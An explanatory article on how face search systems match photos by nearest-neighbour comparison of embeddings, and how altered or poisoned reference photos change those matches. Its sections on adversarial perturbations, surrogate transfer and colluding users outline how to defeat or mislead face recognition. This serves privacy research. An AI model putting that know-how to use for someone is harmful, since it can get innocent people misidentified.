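# Face identification by nearest-neighbour matching of embeddings, and how poisoned photos change its matches

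## How does a face search system put a name to a photo?

Face identification names the person in a photo by comparing it with photos of people whose names are known. Police use it to look for suspects, airlines use it at boarding gates, and public search sites such as PimEyes let anyone upload a face and look for more pictures of it. In most current systems, a pretrained neural network called the feature extractor turns each face image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Two photos of the same person usually get similar embeddings. The reference photos with known names, together with their embeddings, form the gallery, and a new photo that needs a name is a probe. The system computes the probe's embedding, finds the closest embedding in the gallery, which is called nearest-neighbour matching, and returns the name attached to that embedding.

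The name the system returns therefore depends on the stored photos, so anyone who can influence those photos can change the result. People who post pictures online can first add small computed pixel changes, so that a company scraping the pictures gets embeddings that don't match their real faces. An attacker can get a photo into the gallery that makes the system return the wrong person. Someone can also tamper with the images used to train the network. Researchers call all of this poisoning, which means changing images that a system will store or train on so that its later matches go wrong. Whether poisoning works depends a good deal on how the system normally handles an unaltered photo.

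### From photo to embedding

Suppose a shop camera captures a woman called Alice, and the operator, who collects the gallery and runs the search, wants her name. Detection software finds her face in the frame and crops it out. Alignment then rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021), a paper on hiding from face search, resized each aligned face to 112 × 112 pixels. The extractor, written g, maps the resized image to its embedding. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020), another paper on hiding from face search, says an embedding is usually 128 or 512 numbers long.

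Every gallery photo has already gone through the same steps, so the system can compare the probe's embedding with the stored ones instead of comparing pixels. Each comparison yields a similarity score. The operator sets a match threshold, the score below which the system returns no match.

The extractor produces a vector for any input it receives, even an image with no usable face. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows that comparisons involving a face only 32 × 24 pixels can give high similarity scores for two different people. Grother advises keeping such inputs out of the network and expecting reliable results only within a "capture envelope" of tolerable pose, lighting, blur and resolution.

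Naming Alice from her photo is called identification. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. Both tasks can use the same extractor, but verification makes one comparison (1:1), while identification makes one for each of the N gallery entries (1:N). NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that identification is harder because, when the person in the probe is not in the gallery, all N scores have to be low to avoid a false alarm.

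### Two things called "training data"

Earlier deep networks for face recognition were classifiers that assigned each photo a name from a fixed list. Evtimov and colleagues point out that these networks could recognise only the people on that list, such as those in their training photos. Adding a person meant changing the network. Current extractors output a position instead of a name. They are trained to place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart, and this carries over, more or less, to faces that were not in the training photos.

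An operator can therefore add or remove a person without retraining g. To add Dana, the system runs one photo of her through g and stores the resulting vector with her name. It can then match any later probe to her. To remove her, the operator deletes the stored vector and name.

A face search system relies on two collections of photos, and people loosely call both "training data". The extractor's training set contains the labelled faces from which g learned, and the gallery contains the photos to which g is later applied. The two need not have any people in common. In the experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues, the extractors learned from MS-Celeb-1M, a data set of over five million images of more than 85,000 people. The known faces came from FaceScrub, which has over 100,000 images of 530 people. One tenth of each person's FaceScrub images served as probes, and the rest went into the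 gallery along with a million "distractor" images.

A changed photo in the gallery alters one stored vector. This can affect the matches of probes that land near that vector, or near where it should have been, but it doesn't change anyone else's embedding. A changed photo in the extractor's training set can alter g, and therefore every embedding the system computes. The two kinds of poisoning also require different access. Someone who posts selfies on social media may end up in a scraped gallery, but has no reason to think that the operator's network will be trained on those selfies. Evtimov and colleagues describe a company that may download a public, ready-made network, scrape photos and profiles from social media, and release an app that combines the two.

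Cherepanova and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure Face service updates its model on the gallery images that a customer uploads, whereas Amazon's Rekognition seemingly does not, at least not in a way that uses the names. They also criticise Fawkes, an earlier tool for altering one's own photos, for assuming that operators train their models on each individual's data. If they are right, a defence designed to spoil training would have to work by moving gallery embeddings instead.

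Embeddings from different extractors are not comparable, because each network arranges its space in its own way. An operator who replaces the extractor g has to run all the gallery photos through the new one, which requires having kept the photos and not just their vectors.

### Picking the closest name

Let the gallery hold n photos x₁, …, xₙ with names y₁, …, yₙ. Most systems scale each embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere:

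eᵢ = g(xᵢ) / ‖g(xᵢ)‖

For a probe with scaled embedding p, the usual similarity measure is the cosine of the angle θ between p and eᵢ. For vectors of length 1, this is their dot product, p·eᵢ. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule finds the gallery photo with the highest cosine and returns the name attached to it if that cosine reaches the threshold T. Otherwise it returns no match.

Some papers describe the same rule in terms of distance. Nothing hangs on the choice, as a line of algebra shows:

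‖p − e‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖e‖² − 2p·e = 1 + 1 − 2cosθ = 2 − 2cosθ

As the cosine rises, the squared distance falls, so ranking the gallery by either measure gives the same order. A cosine threshold of 0.8 is a squared-distance threshold of 0.4. Evtimov and colleagues define this same distance, with the scaling written into the formula. Without the scaling, the two orders can differ. For a probe at (1, 0), a gallery vector at (3, 0) has a higher cosine than one at (1, 1) because it points in the probe's direction, but the vector at (1, 1) is closer in plain distance.

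An operator with several photos per person can instead use k-neighbour voting, in which the system takes the k closest gallery photos and returns the most common name among them. This reduces the effect of a single odd photo. It is of little use when each person has only one photo, because with k = 3, for example, the three closest photos have three different names and the vote is a tie.

Averaged templates work differently ("template" is the industry's word for a stored embedding). The system adds up a person's embeddings, scales the sum back to length 1, and stores only the result:

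m = (e₁ + … + eᵣ) / ‖e₁ + … + eᵣ‖

where r is the number of photos of that person. Each person then occupies one point, somewhere in the middle of their photos, and the 1-nearest-neighbour rule runs on those points. Averaging saves storage and smooths out differences in lighting and pose. It also throws away the outlying photos, which were sometimes the ones that would have matched a probe taken at an unusual angle.

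### An example on a circle

If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, they would lie on a circle instead of a sphere, and one angle would describe each photo. Suppose the gallery has two photos of Alice, at 10° and 20°, and one each of Dana at 40°, Bob at 60° and Carla at 100°. The threshold is a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of about 37°. Alice walks past the shop camera, and her probe is at 15°. Later, the camera photographs a stranger who is not in the gallery, and that probe is at 140°.

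| Gallery photo | Angle | Cosine with Alice's probe (15°) | Squared distance | Cosine with the stranger (140°) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, photo 1 | 10° | 0.996 | 0.008 | −0.643 | 3.286 |
| Alice, photo 2 | 20° | 0.996 | 0.008 | −0.500 | 3.000 |
| Dana | 40° | 0.906 | 0.187 | −0.174 | 2.347 |
| Bob | 60° | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.174 | 1.653 |
| Carla | 100° | 0.087 | 1.826 | 0.766 | 0.468 |

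Alice's probe matches her own photos at 0.996, so the system returns "Alice". Dana's photo, at 0.906, is also above the 0.8 threshold, but Alice's photos are closer. If Alice's photos were missing from the gallery, the system would return "Dana" with no indication of an error. The stranger's nearest neighbour is Carla, at 0.766, which is below the threshold, so the system correctly returns no match.

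Different matching rules can return different names for the same photo. Suppose a poorly lit photo of Alice lands at 31°, which is 9° from Dana and 11° from Alice's nearer photo. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule returns "Dana", but a vote among the three closest photos returns "Alice", by two to one. With averaged templates, Alice is at 15°, 16° from the new photo, so the system returns "Dana".

No threshold prevents every error. If a stranger's photo lands at 130°, it is 30° from Carla, a cosine of 0.866, and the system wrongly returns her name. Raising the threshold to 0.9 fixes that case, but a bad photo of Carla herself could also land at 130°, and the system would then fail to identify her.

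The same matching rules apply in 512 dimensions as on a circle, but a circle makes the embeddings look more crowded than they are. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so there is room for the embeddings of a great many people to stay well apart.

### Searching millions of vectors

The simplest search compares the probe with every embedding in the gallery. With 12 million embeddings of 512 numbers each, this takes about six billion multiplications, and storing the embeddings takes about 25 gigabytes at four bytes per number. One server can handle this, but not for thousands of searches at once.

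Faster methods do some of the work beforehand. A common one sorts the gallery into clusters of nearby vectors. When a probe arrives, the system compares it with the cluster centres and searches only the few closest clusters. Other methods link each vector to its neighbours and follow the links towards the probe, or compress the vectors so that each comparison takes less computation. All of these can occasionally miss the true nearest neighbour, for instance when it lies just inside a cluster that the search skipped.

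Building an index in advance can make searches much faster. In NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, one entrant took only 3 times as long to search a gallery 30 times bigger, roughly as if search time grew with the cube root of gallery size. However, the index took almost 11 hours to build from 691,282 templates. More recently, ROC, a face recognition vendor, reported searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in NIST's tests.

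### Counting the errors

The simplest measure of success, rank-k accuracy, ignores the threshold and gives the share of probes whose true identity appears among the k closest gallery images. At rank 1, the closest image must show the right person. Rank-50 accuracy is easier for the system to achieve, and so harder to reduce for anyone trying to hide from it. Cherepanova and colleagues argue that it is the more realistic test, because police often compile a list of suspects instead of a single name. On unaltered FaceScrub photos, with the million distractors in the gallery, they measured 93.7% at rank 1 and 95.4% at rank 50 for Amazon Rekognition. Azure Face reached 90.5% at rank 1 on a much smaller gallery without distractors. These baselines matter for judging any tool that promises to hide people, since Rekognition failed to rank the right person first for about 6% of probes even with unaltered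 photos.

Rank-k accuracy measures only searches for people who are in the gallery. A system that always returns its 50 closest images will do so even for someone who isn't in the gallery. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this set-up at 100%, and a human reviewer has to reject the wrong candidates.

Two further measures bring in the threshold. NIST defines them as follows:

- The false negative identification rate (FNIR, or miss rate) comes from searches for people who are in the gallery. It is the share of those searches that fail to return the right person with a score at or above T.
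- The false positive identification rate (FPIR, or false alarm rate) comes from searches for people who are not in the gallery. It is the share of those searches that return anybody at all with a score at or above T.

Raising T lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. Operators usually choose T to meet a target false positive rate, which depends on the use. An airline boarding passengers without human checks needs false positives to be rare. A detective who will look through the candidates can set T to zero and work from ranks. Grother also describes an intermediate approach, which he labels the Clearview AI version after the company that sells face search to police. If a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, the investigator may lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads.

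How strict T must be depends on the size of the gallery. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that one comparison between two different people reaches the threshold. If the comparisons were independent, a stranger's search of N people would raise a false alarm with probability

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Grother cites Apple's figure for Face ID, a false match rate of about one in a million. That is low enough for unlocking a phone, but in a gallery of 12 million it would produce twelve false matches per search on average, and almost every search would give a false alarm. To limit false alarms to 1 search in 500, the false match rate f would have to be about 1 in 6 billion. The formula is only a guide because it assumes that comparisons are independent, and real galleries contain twins, siblings and other people with similar embeddings.

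Scores can be interpreted only in relation to the algorithm that produced them. NIST warns that they are not probabilities, and that one developer's scale may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. Grother illustrates this with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair 0.562, but this was a failed match because two in a thousand pairs of different people score as high. Any test of altered photos that applies one extractor's threshold to another's scores is therefore open to question.

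### How accurate is it now?

NIST runs the main public test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which tries developers' algorithms on photos the developers never see. Its best-known search uses a gallery with one mugshot of each of 12 million people (NIST, 2021). By 2018 the error rate on 12 million identities had dropped below 0.2%, according to the NIST report that Evtimov and colleagues cite. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put NEC's miss rate in the evaluation at 0.15%. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all the mugshot categories. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported the same month that the gaps between developers were narrowing.

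When miss rates are this low, the photos that still fail are more informative than the rates. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of photos of 12 million other people, then searched for it using other pictures from his life. In the 2026 edition, which used ten algorithms, the portrait ranked first with a high score when he searched with a photo in heavy shadow, one with his head pitched by 55°, and one in full profile. Three other photos did worse. With one, the portrait ranked first but with a weak score. With another, only one algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15. With the third, the portrait did not appear in the top 50. These searches cover only one man, so they don't give an error rate. He is also an easy subject, because men are easier to recognise than women except in their teens, according to the same talk.

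NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. These searches would count as successes in a system that uses only ranks, but as misses in one with a strict score threshold.

Age affects accuracy more than the headline figures show. Grother reports results for a February 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million border-crossing photos. For people enrolled as young teenagers and searched ten years later, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Other algorithms did much better, but a teenager's face changes quickly while the stored vector stays the same.

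False positive rates also differ between demographic groups. In NIST's tests, one algorithm raised false alarms on East Asian women about 200 times as often as on East European women, while for another the ratio was no more than three. Part of the difference arises because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so there were more chances of a false match for East Asian women. If people are mostly confused with others of their own sex and region, this accounts for a factor of three or four. The rest presumably comes from the extractor, which places faces from some groups closer together than faces from others. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches had wrongly identified them, and Grother's talk includes both cases.

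Grother says face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the gallery, the stored photo is not too old, the probe has only limited quality problems, and the image "is not manipulated". NIST's mugshots and border photos come from official cameras, and the people in them had little chance to edit the files before enrolment. When a gallery is scraped from social media, the people in the photos often had the files first and could have edited them.

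## Why do photos of one person land close together, and what can move one away?

Editing a photo before uploading it affects face search only if the edit moves the photo's embedding. Brightening a selfie usually moves its embedding very little, because engineers train extractors to give similar embeddings to photos of the same person under different lighting, poses and cameras. But that training covers only the kinds of variation found in real photos, and other changes can move the embedding a long way.

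### Learning from triplets

Before training, a network's embeddings have nothing to do with identity. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the current embeddings are arranged. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, computed the loss on photos in groups of three: an anchor, another photo of the same person (the positive) and a photo of someone else (the negative). If d is the squared distance between two scaled embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

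L = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α)

Each training triplet has two photos of one person and one photo of someone else. Training moves the embeddings of the two matching photos closer together and pushes the third away. The margin α, which was 0.2 in FaceNet, sets how much farther away the third has to be. While a triplet meets that condition, its loss is zero and it doesn't affect the weights.

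Suppose Alice's two photos are at 10° and 20° on a circle and Dana's is at 40°. With Alice's first photo as the anchor, the squared distance is 0.030 to her second photo and 0.268 to Dana's, so the condition holds and the loss is zero. If Dana's photo were at 30°, its squared distance from the anchor would be only 0.121. The system would still match Alice correctly, but the loss would be 0.110, and training would keep pushing Dana's photo away.

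Most random triplets already meet the condition, so Schroff and colleagues looked for harder ones within batches of about 1,800 photos. Always taking the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, giving the same output for every face. They therefore used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

### Learning with an angular margin

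The number of possible triplets grows explosively with the size of the data set. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, avoided this by going back to a classifier, with a final layer that holds one vector for each person in the training set. Both these vectors and the embeddings have length 1, so each person's vector acts as a centre for that person's photos. Let θ₀ be the angle between a photo's embedding and its own person's centre, and θⱼ the angle to the centre of another person j. The loss for that photo is

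L = −log [ exp(s·cos(θ₀ + m)) / ( exp(s·cos(θ₀ + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the right person, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. The scale s, set to 64, multiplies the cosines so that the share can get very close to 0 or 1. Adding the margin m, which is 0.5 radians or about 28.6°, to θ₀ makes the photo count as farther from its own centre than it is. To get a low loss, the photo has to be more than 28.6° closer to its own centre than to any other.

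Suppose a photo is 40° from its own centre and 60° from the only other centre. Without the margin, its loss would be about 0.00000004, and training would leave it where it is. With the margin, the 40° counts as 68.6° and the loss is 8.7, so training pulls the photo towards its own centre. CosFace, a close relative of ArcFace, subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.

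Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect on a network trained with half a million photos of 10,000 people. Without the margin, training photos were on average 51° from the middle of their own person's photos, and that middle was on average 59° from the middle of the nearest other person's photos. With the margin, the averages were 38° and 66°. In the same experiments, ArcFace reached 95.6% accuracy on a test that pairs frontal photos with profiles, compared with 91.9% for a triplet loss.

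### People who were not in the training set

The final layer has no vector for anyone outside the training set, so it cannot identify Dana. Deng and colleagues therefore discard it after training and keep only the part of the network that outputs the 512-number embedding.

Recognising people who were absent from training is called open-set recognition. It works because a network has to learn features that distinguish faces in general to separate tens of thousands of people, each in many poses and kinds of light. This gives reason to expect success but doesn't guarantee it. Schroff and colleagues complained that with earlier classifiers one had to hope that an inner layer would generalise to new faces. Their triplet loss at least acts directly on the distances used in a search, and they tested it on a million photos of people outside the training set.

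People who weren't in the training data are still harder to match than people who were. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, identified people who appear in both training and test data, then removed them from the test without changing the extractor. The share of same-person pairs the extractor missed rose by a factor of 3.6 at a threshold that one in 10,000 pairs of different people would pass, and by a factor of 13.9 at a threshold that one in a million would pass. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. This is probably because margin losses push the training identities especially far apart, so a test with many of those people allows a lower threshold and produces fewer misses. Most people in a scraped gallery are not celebrities from a training set, so their embeddings are probably closer to other people's than benchmark results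 suggest.

### MagFace and the current leaders

Matching by cosine ignores how long an embedding was before scaling. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, used this spare number to record how recognisable the photo is. If a is the length of the unscaled embedding, MagFace changes the ArcFace loss in two ways:

- The fixed margin m becomes m(a), which grows with length. A long embedding therefore has to be closer to its person's centre.
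- An extra term, λ·r(a), shrinks as length grows, so the network gains by making embeddings longer. The constant λ sets how much this matters.

The network can give a sharp frontal photo a long embedding because it can also place the photo near the centre. For a blurred photo, the larger margin that comes with a longer embedding would raise the training loss too much, so the embedding stays short and lands farther out. ArcFace is the special case with a constant margin and no extra term. MagFace improved accuracy only slightly on easy benchmarks (99.83% against 99.81% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, a set of news photos), but the embedding lengths have other uses. For instance, an operator who builds averaged templates can add up the unscaled embeddings so that clear photos count for more.

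Margin losses still produce the best results, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025), which also reports that no single network architecture is best for every task. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, can be slightly more accurate than the older convolutional networks when the training set is very large. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer trained on WebFace42M, which has 42.5 million photos of two million people. In March 2025 the model ranked first on the academic track of a public face recognition challenge. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) lists LVFace and a convolutional network called TopoFR as recent academic leaders, and ArcFace as the standard open baseline. Some designs, such as *FaceMoE* (2026), are specialised for very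 small or blurred faces.

The ranking of the leading face recognition models means little. On IJB-C, a benchmark of 3,531 people, LVFace accepted 97.25% of same-person pairs and TopoFR accepted 97.10%, with thresholds set so that one in 100,000 different-person pairs would also be accepted. Both models were trained on WebFace42M, and Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the people in IJB-C are also in that training set.

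### Moving an embedding with small pixel changes

A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels contains 37,632 colour values, three per pixel. Training photos vary in pose, lighting and blur, but they don't contain small, coordinated shifts across thousands of these values. Neither the triplet loss nor the margin loss limits how strongly the extractor responds to such shifts.

Random noise of the same size does little because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose that changing any colour value by one step moves the embedding one unit forwards or backwards along some direction. If all 37,632 values change by one step at random, the total shift is typically about √37,632, or 194 units. If someone chooses the sign of each change so that they all push forwards, the total shift is 37,632 units. Real extractors are not this simple, but the arithmetic shows how changes that are hard to see can add up to a large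 shift.

The signs come from the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, how much a chosen quantity would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights for given photos. Here the weights stay fixed and the photo changes. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call the added changes an adversarial perturbation. For a user who wants to hide, the general problem is to find the pixel changes δ that

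maximise ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖² subject to V(x, x + δ) ≤ B

where x is the original photo, e(x) is its scaled embedding, V measures how different the two photos look, and B is the visibility budget. A simple choice for V is the largest change to any colour value. Another is a score from a separate network that estimates how different two images look to people. Instead of setting a fixed limit, Cherepanova and colleagues subtract a penalty for visible change from the quantity they maximise. Someone who wants to match a particular person would minimise the distance to that person's embedding instead.

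In each step of the usual method, the software runs the current version of the photo through the extractor and measures how far its embedding is from the original's. It then works backwards through the network to get the gradient of that distance for every colour value. It raises values with a positive gradient by a small fixed amount and lowers those with a negative gradient by the same amount, then trims the changes if they exceed the budget. The software repeats this step, often dozens of times. The first step may need a little random noise, because the distance starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero.

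A photo's embedding doesn't have to move very far to end up closer to another person. In the ArcFace measurements on LFW, the centre of one person's embeddings was on average 67° from the centre of the nearest other person's. An embedding that starts at the first centre and moves straight towards the second is closer to the second after about 33°.

### Surrogate models and transfer

Computing the gradient requires the extractor's weights. Kilany and Mahfouz call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has them, and "black-box" if the attacker doesn't know the model's details. A person posting selfies is nearly always limited to black-box attacks, since companies such as Amazon and Microsoft don't publish their extractors. The usual solution is to compute the perturbation on a known extractor, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the operator's. This effect is called transfer,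 and *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes both Fawkes and Cherepanova and colleagues' LowKey as relying on it.

A perturbation can transfer even if the two extractors don't agree closely. In the simplified example above, suppose changing a colour value pushes the embedding the same way in both extractors only 52% of the time. The perturbation then moves the operator's embedding by (0.52 − 0.48) × 37,632, or about 1,500 units. This is far less than it moves the surrogate's embedding, but nearly eight times as much as random noise would move the operator's.

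Different extractors are likely to arrange faces somewhat similarly, because developers train them on similar collections of celebrity photos, align the faces in the same way and use related losses. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found that the arrangements are alike. They used ArcFace embeddings as probes to search a gallery of embeddings from AdaFace, another margin-trained extractor. On one data set, the right person ranked first for 0.57% of the unmodified probes, about as often as by guessing. After they applied a single rotation to the probes, learned from photos of other people, the right person ranked first 98.5% of the time. A rotation doesn't change the angles between embeddings, so the two extractors must place people in much the same way relative to one another. For two other pairs of extractors, the results after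 rotation were 77% and 78%.

These tests used ordinary photos. Two extractors could arrange ordinary faces alike and still respond differently to an artificial pixel pattern, so transfer has to be tested separately. Cherepanova and colleagues did this in 2021 with eight extractors, made by training each of four architectures (50- and 152-layer versions of ResNet and of a variant called IR) once with ArcFace and once with CosFace. They altered the gallery photos of 100 people using one extractor as the surrogate, then searched with unaltered probes on all eight. The table gives rank-50 accuracy, so lower figures mean the altered photos hid people better. With unaltered gallery photos, accuracy was about 97% for every extractor.

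| Surrogate model | Search on the surrogate itself | Average on the other 3 of its family | Average on the 4 of the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-50, ArcFace | 0.4% | 23.1% | 44.7% |
| IR-50, CosFace | 0.3% | 5.7% | 27.3% |
| IR-152, ArcFace | 0.1% | 18.1% | 46.6% |
| IR-152, CosFace | 0.5% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, ArcFace | 0.9% | 18.3% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50, CosFace | 0.2% | 16.3% | 38.6% |
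| ResNet-152, ArcFace | 0.3% | 7.2% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-152, CosFace | 0.5% | 6.9% | 19.6% |

Perturbations worked almost perfectly on the surrogate itself, and in every row they transferred better to extractors from the surrogate's family than to others. On average, the search still found the right person for 12% of probes when the two extractors were from the same family and for 31% when they were not, possibly because the families treat fine detail differently. ResNets shrink the image in an early step that IR networks leave out, so a pattern tuned to one family may partly disappear in the other.

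Cherepanova and colleagues also conclude that perturbations transfer better between extractors trained with the same loss, but their figures support this only for photos altered using an ArcFace extractor. If we exclude pairs with the same architecture and depth, those photos left 26% of probes recognisable to other ArcFace extractors and 34% to CosFace ones. Photos altered using a CosFace extractor left 20% recognisable to other CosFace extractors and 19% to ArcFace ones. A shared loss may still help, since it affects which differences between faces the network magnifies, but architecture mattered much more in this test.

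A perturbation computed on a single surrogate depends partly on peculiarities of that network. Using several surrogates at once favours changes that affect all of them, which are more likely to affect an unknown extractor too. Cherepanova and colleagues combined the four 152-layer extractors, and rank-50 accuracy fell to about 3% on the four 50-layer ones, which they had not used to compute the changes. Penalising visible change more heavily raised accuracy to 22%, so the perturbations that transferred better were also more visible.

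The same researchers had trained all eight extractors, which were convolutional networks, on the same data set, MS-Celeb-1M. This probably made transfer easier than it would be against an unrelated system. None of the eight was a vision transformer like LVFace. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried LowKey's photos on a vision transformer, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's CLIP, the protection failed.

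## How does a spurious feature in the reference photos change the nearest match?

Suppose Alice alters all her photos before posting them, and an operator scrapes them into a gallery. This changes only the vectors stored under her name. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say such alterations aim to make a system associate a person with spurious features, which the extractor responds to in the altered photos but which ordinary photos of the person lack. A nearest-neighbour search involves no further training, so the association is only that Alice's stored vectors are in the wrong place, away from the vectors her ordinary photos would produce.

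Later, a shop camera takes an ordinary photo of Alice. This probe photo lacks the spurious feature, so its embedding falls where those of her ordinary photos usually do. Whether the system identifies her depends on which stored vector is nearest.

### The match condition

Let a be the distance from the probe to Alice's closest reference photo, D the distance to the closest reference photo of anyone else, and t the largest distance that the match threshold allows. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule names Alice correctly only if

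a < D and a ≤ t

Alice can break this condition if she raises a by moving her own references away from her real face, or lowers D by placing photos with other names near it. Lowering D usually takes help from other people.

The triangle inequality shows how far a reference has to move. Suppose one of Alice's references was at distance r from the probe before she altered it, and the alteration shifts its embedding by s. Going from the old position to the new one by way of the probe cannot be shorter than going directly, so

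s ≤ r + (new distance to the probe)

The new distance is therefore at least s − r. If s is greater than r + D, the new distance is greater than D, so someone else's photo is nearer than the reference. Likewise, if s is greater than r + t, the new distance is greater than t, so the reference fails the threshold. A shift larger than r plus the smaller of D and t is always enough to stop the reference from being the match.

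By the same inequality, the new distance is at most r + s, so if s is less than D − r, the reference is still closer to the probe than anyone else's. If s is between D − r and D + r, whether the match changes depends on the direction of the shift.

These results hold for plain distances and for angles, but not for squared distances, which can violate the triangle inequality. On the circle from the earlier example, the squared distance from 0° to 20° is 0.121, about twice the sum of the squared distances for the two 10° steps between them.

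In that example, Alice's probe is at 15°, her references are at 10° and 20°, and Dana's is at 40°. So r is 5° for both of Alice's photos and D is 25°. Shifting one of Alice's photos by more than 30° always puts it farther from the probe than Dana's, and shifting it by less than 20° never does. The result of a 22° shift depends on its direction. It moves the photo at 10° either to −12°, which is 27° from the probe and farther than Dana's, or to 32°, which is 17° from the probe and still closer than Dana's.

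In 512 dimensions, a shift smaller than the guaranteed figure is usually enough. If r is 30° and D is 65°, only a shift of more than 95° is certain to change the match. That figure assumes the worst case, in which the shift passes straight through the probe's position. Alice is unlikely to get such a shift, since most directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. For a perpendicular shift, the cosine of the new angle is cos r × cos s, so the reference stops being the nearest match once s passes about 61°.

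Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument in *Fawkes*. Their tool alters a user's photos so that their embeddings move towards that of a very different-looking person, the landmark. They argued that the system would misidentify the user's ordinary photos as long as somebody else in it resembled the user more than the altered photos did, so the altered photos don't have to reach the landmark. In one test, the researchers stopped altering each photo when its embedding was at 20% of its original distance from the landmark, and the system still never recognised the user. That system was a trained classifier, and the user had computed the changes on the same extractor, so the test was easy.

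If Alice has several references, a is the smallest of their distances, so the system misses her only if every reference moves far enough.

### Alice on the far side of the circle

Now suppose Alice's alterations move her two references to 150° and 160°. Everyone else's photos stay in place, and the threshold is still a cosine of 0.8.

| Gallery photo | Angle | Cosine with Alice's probe (15°) | Cosine with the stranger (140°) |
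|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, photo 1 | 150° | −0.707 | 0.985 |
| Alice, photo 2 | 160° | −0.819 | 0.940 |
| Dana | 40° | 0.906 | −0.174 |
| Bob | 60° | 0.707 | 0.174 |
| Carla | 100° | 0.087 | 0.766 |

Alice's probe now matches Dana at 0.906, so the system returns "Dana". If Dana were not in the gallery, the closest photo would be Bob's, at 0.707, and the system would return no match. Alice avoids identification in both cases, but in the first the system misidentifies her as Dana. Dana did nothing to her own photo. She is matched because the extractor places her closest to Alice in the gallery.

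The stranger at 140°, who isn't in the gallery, used to get no match. Now he is 10° from one of Alice's altered photos, so the system names him "Alice" with a cosine of 0.985. A bad photo of Carla that lands at 130° would also be matched to "Alice", because it is 30° from Carla's own reference but only 20° from Alice's.

The circle exaggerates this second kind of error because it is much more crowded than a space of 512 dimensions. According to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, photos altered with Fawkes or LowKey typically end up far from all ordinary faces, so strangers should rarely match them. An ordinary photo of the user then has no close match. A system with a strict threshold returns nothing, while a system that always returns a ranked list shows other people with low scores. An operator can treat those low scores as a warning and check the probe some other way.

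False matches become more likely if the alteration aims at a real person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe how two users could collude. User A alters photos to match user B's real embeddings, and the system then labels ordinary photos of B as A with high confidence. Something similar could happen to Fawkes's landmark person. When the user and the operator had the same extractor, plots by Shan and colleagues showed the embeddings of the altered photos among those of the landmark person's own photos. If that person walked past the shop camera and wasn't in the gallery, the system might well name them "Alice".

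This assumes that the probe is an ordinary photo. If the operator searches with one of Alice's altered selfies, which might land at 155°, it is 5° from both of her references and matches them at 0.996. *Protego* (2025), which presents a newer photo-altering tool, treats this as the hard case because protected photos of the same person often form dense clusters. Older tools made such searches only slightly less successful. The tool in *Protego* reportedly prevents these matches too, but most altered photos protect the user only if the operator searches with an unaltered photo.

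### Search compared with a trained classifier

Some systems train a classifier on the gallery instead of searching it. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, distinguishes Fawkes, a poisoning tool that assumes a trained classifier, from LowKey and FoggySight, which assume nearest-neighbour matching.

The simplest such classifier keeps the extractor fixed and adds one linear layer with a set of weights for each person, much like the final layer that ArcFace discards after training. Training adjusts these weights so that the classifier names the stored photos correctly. If Alice's stored photos are all altered, her weights fit the altered photos, and nothing in training teaches the classifier to assign her name to the region where the embeddings of her real face lie.

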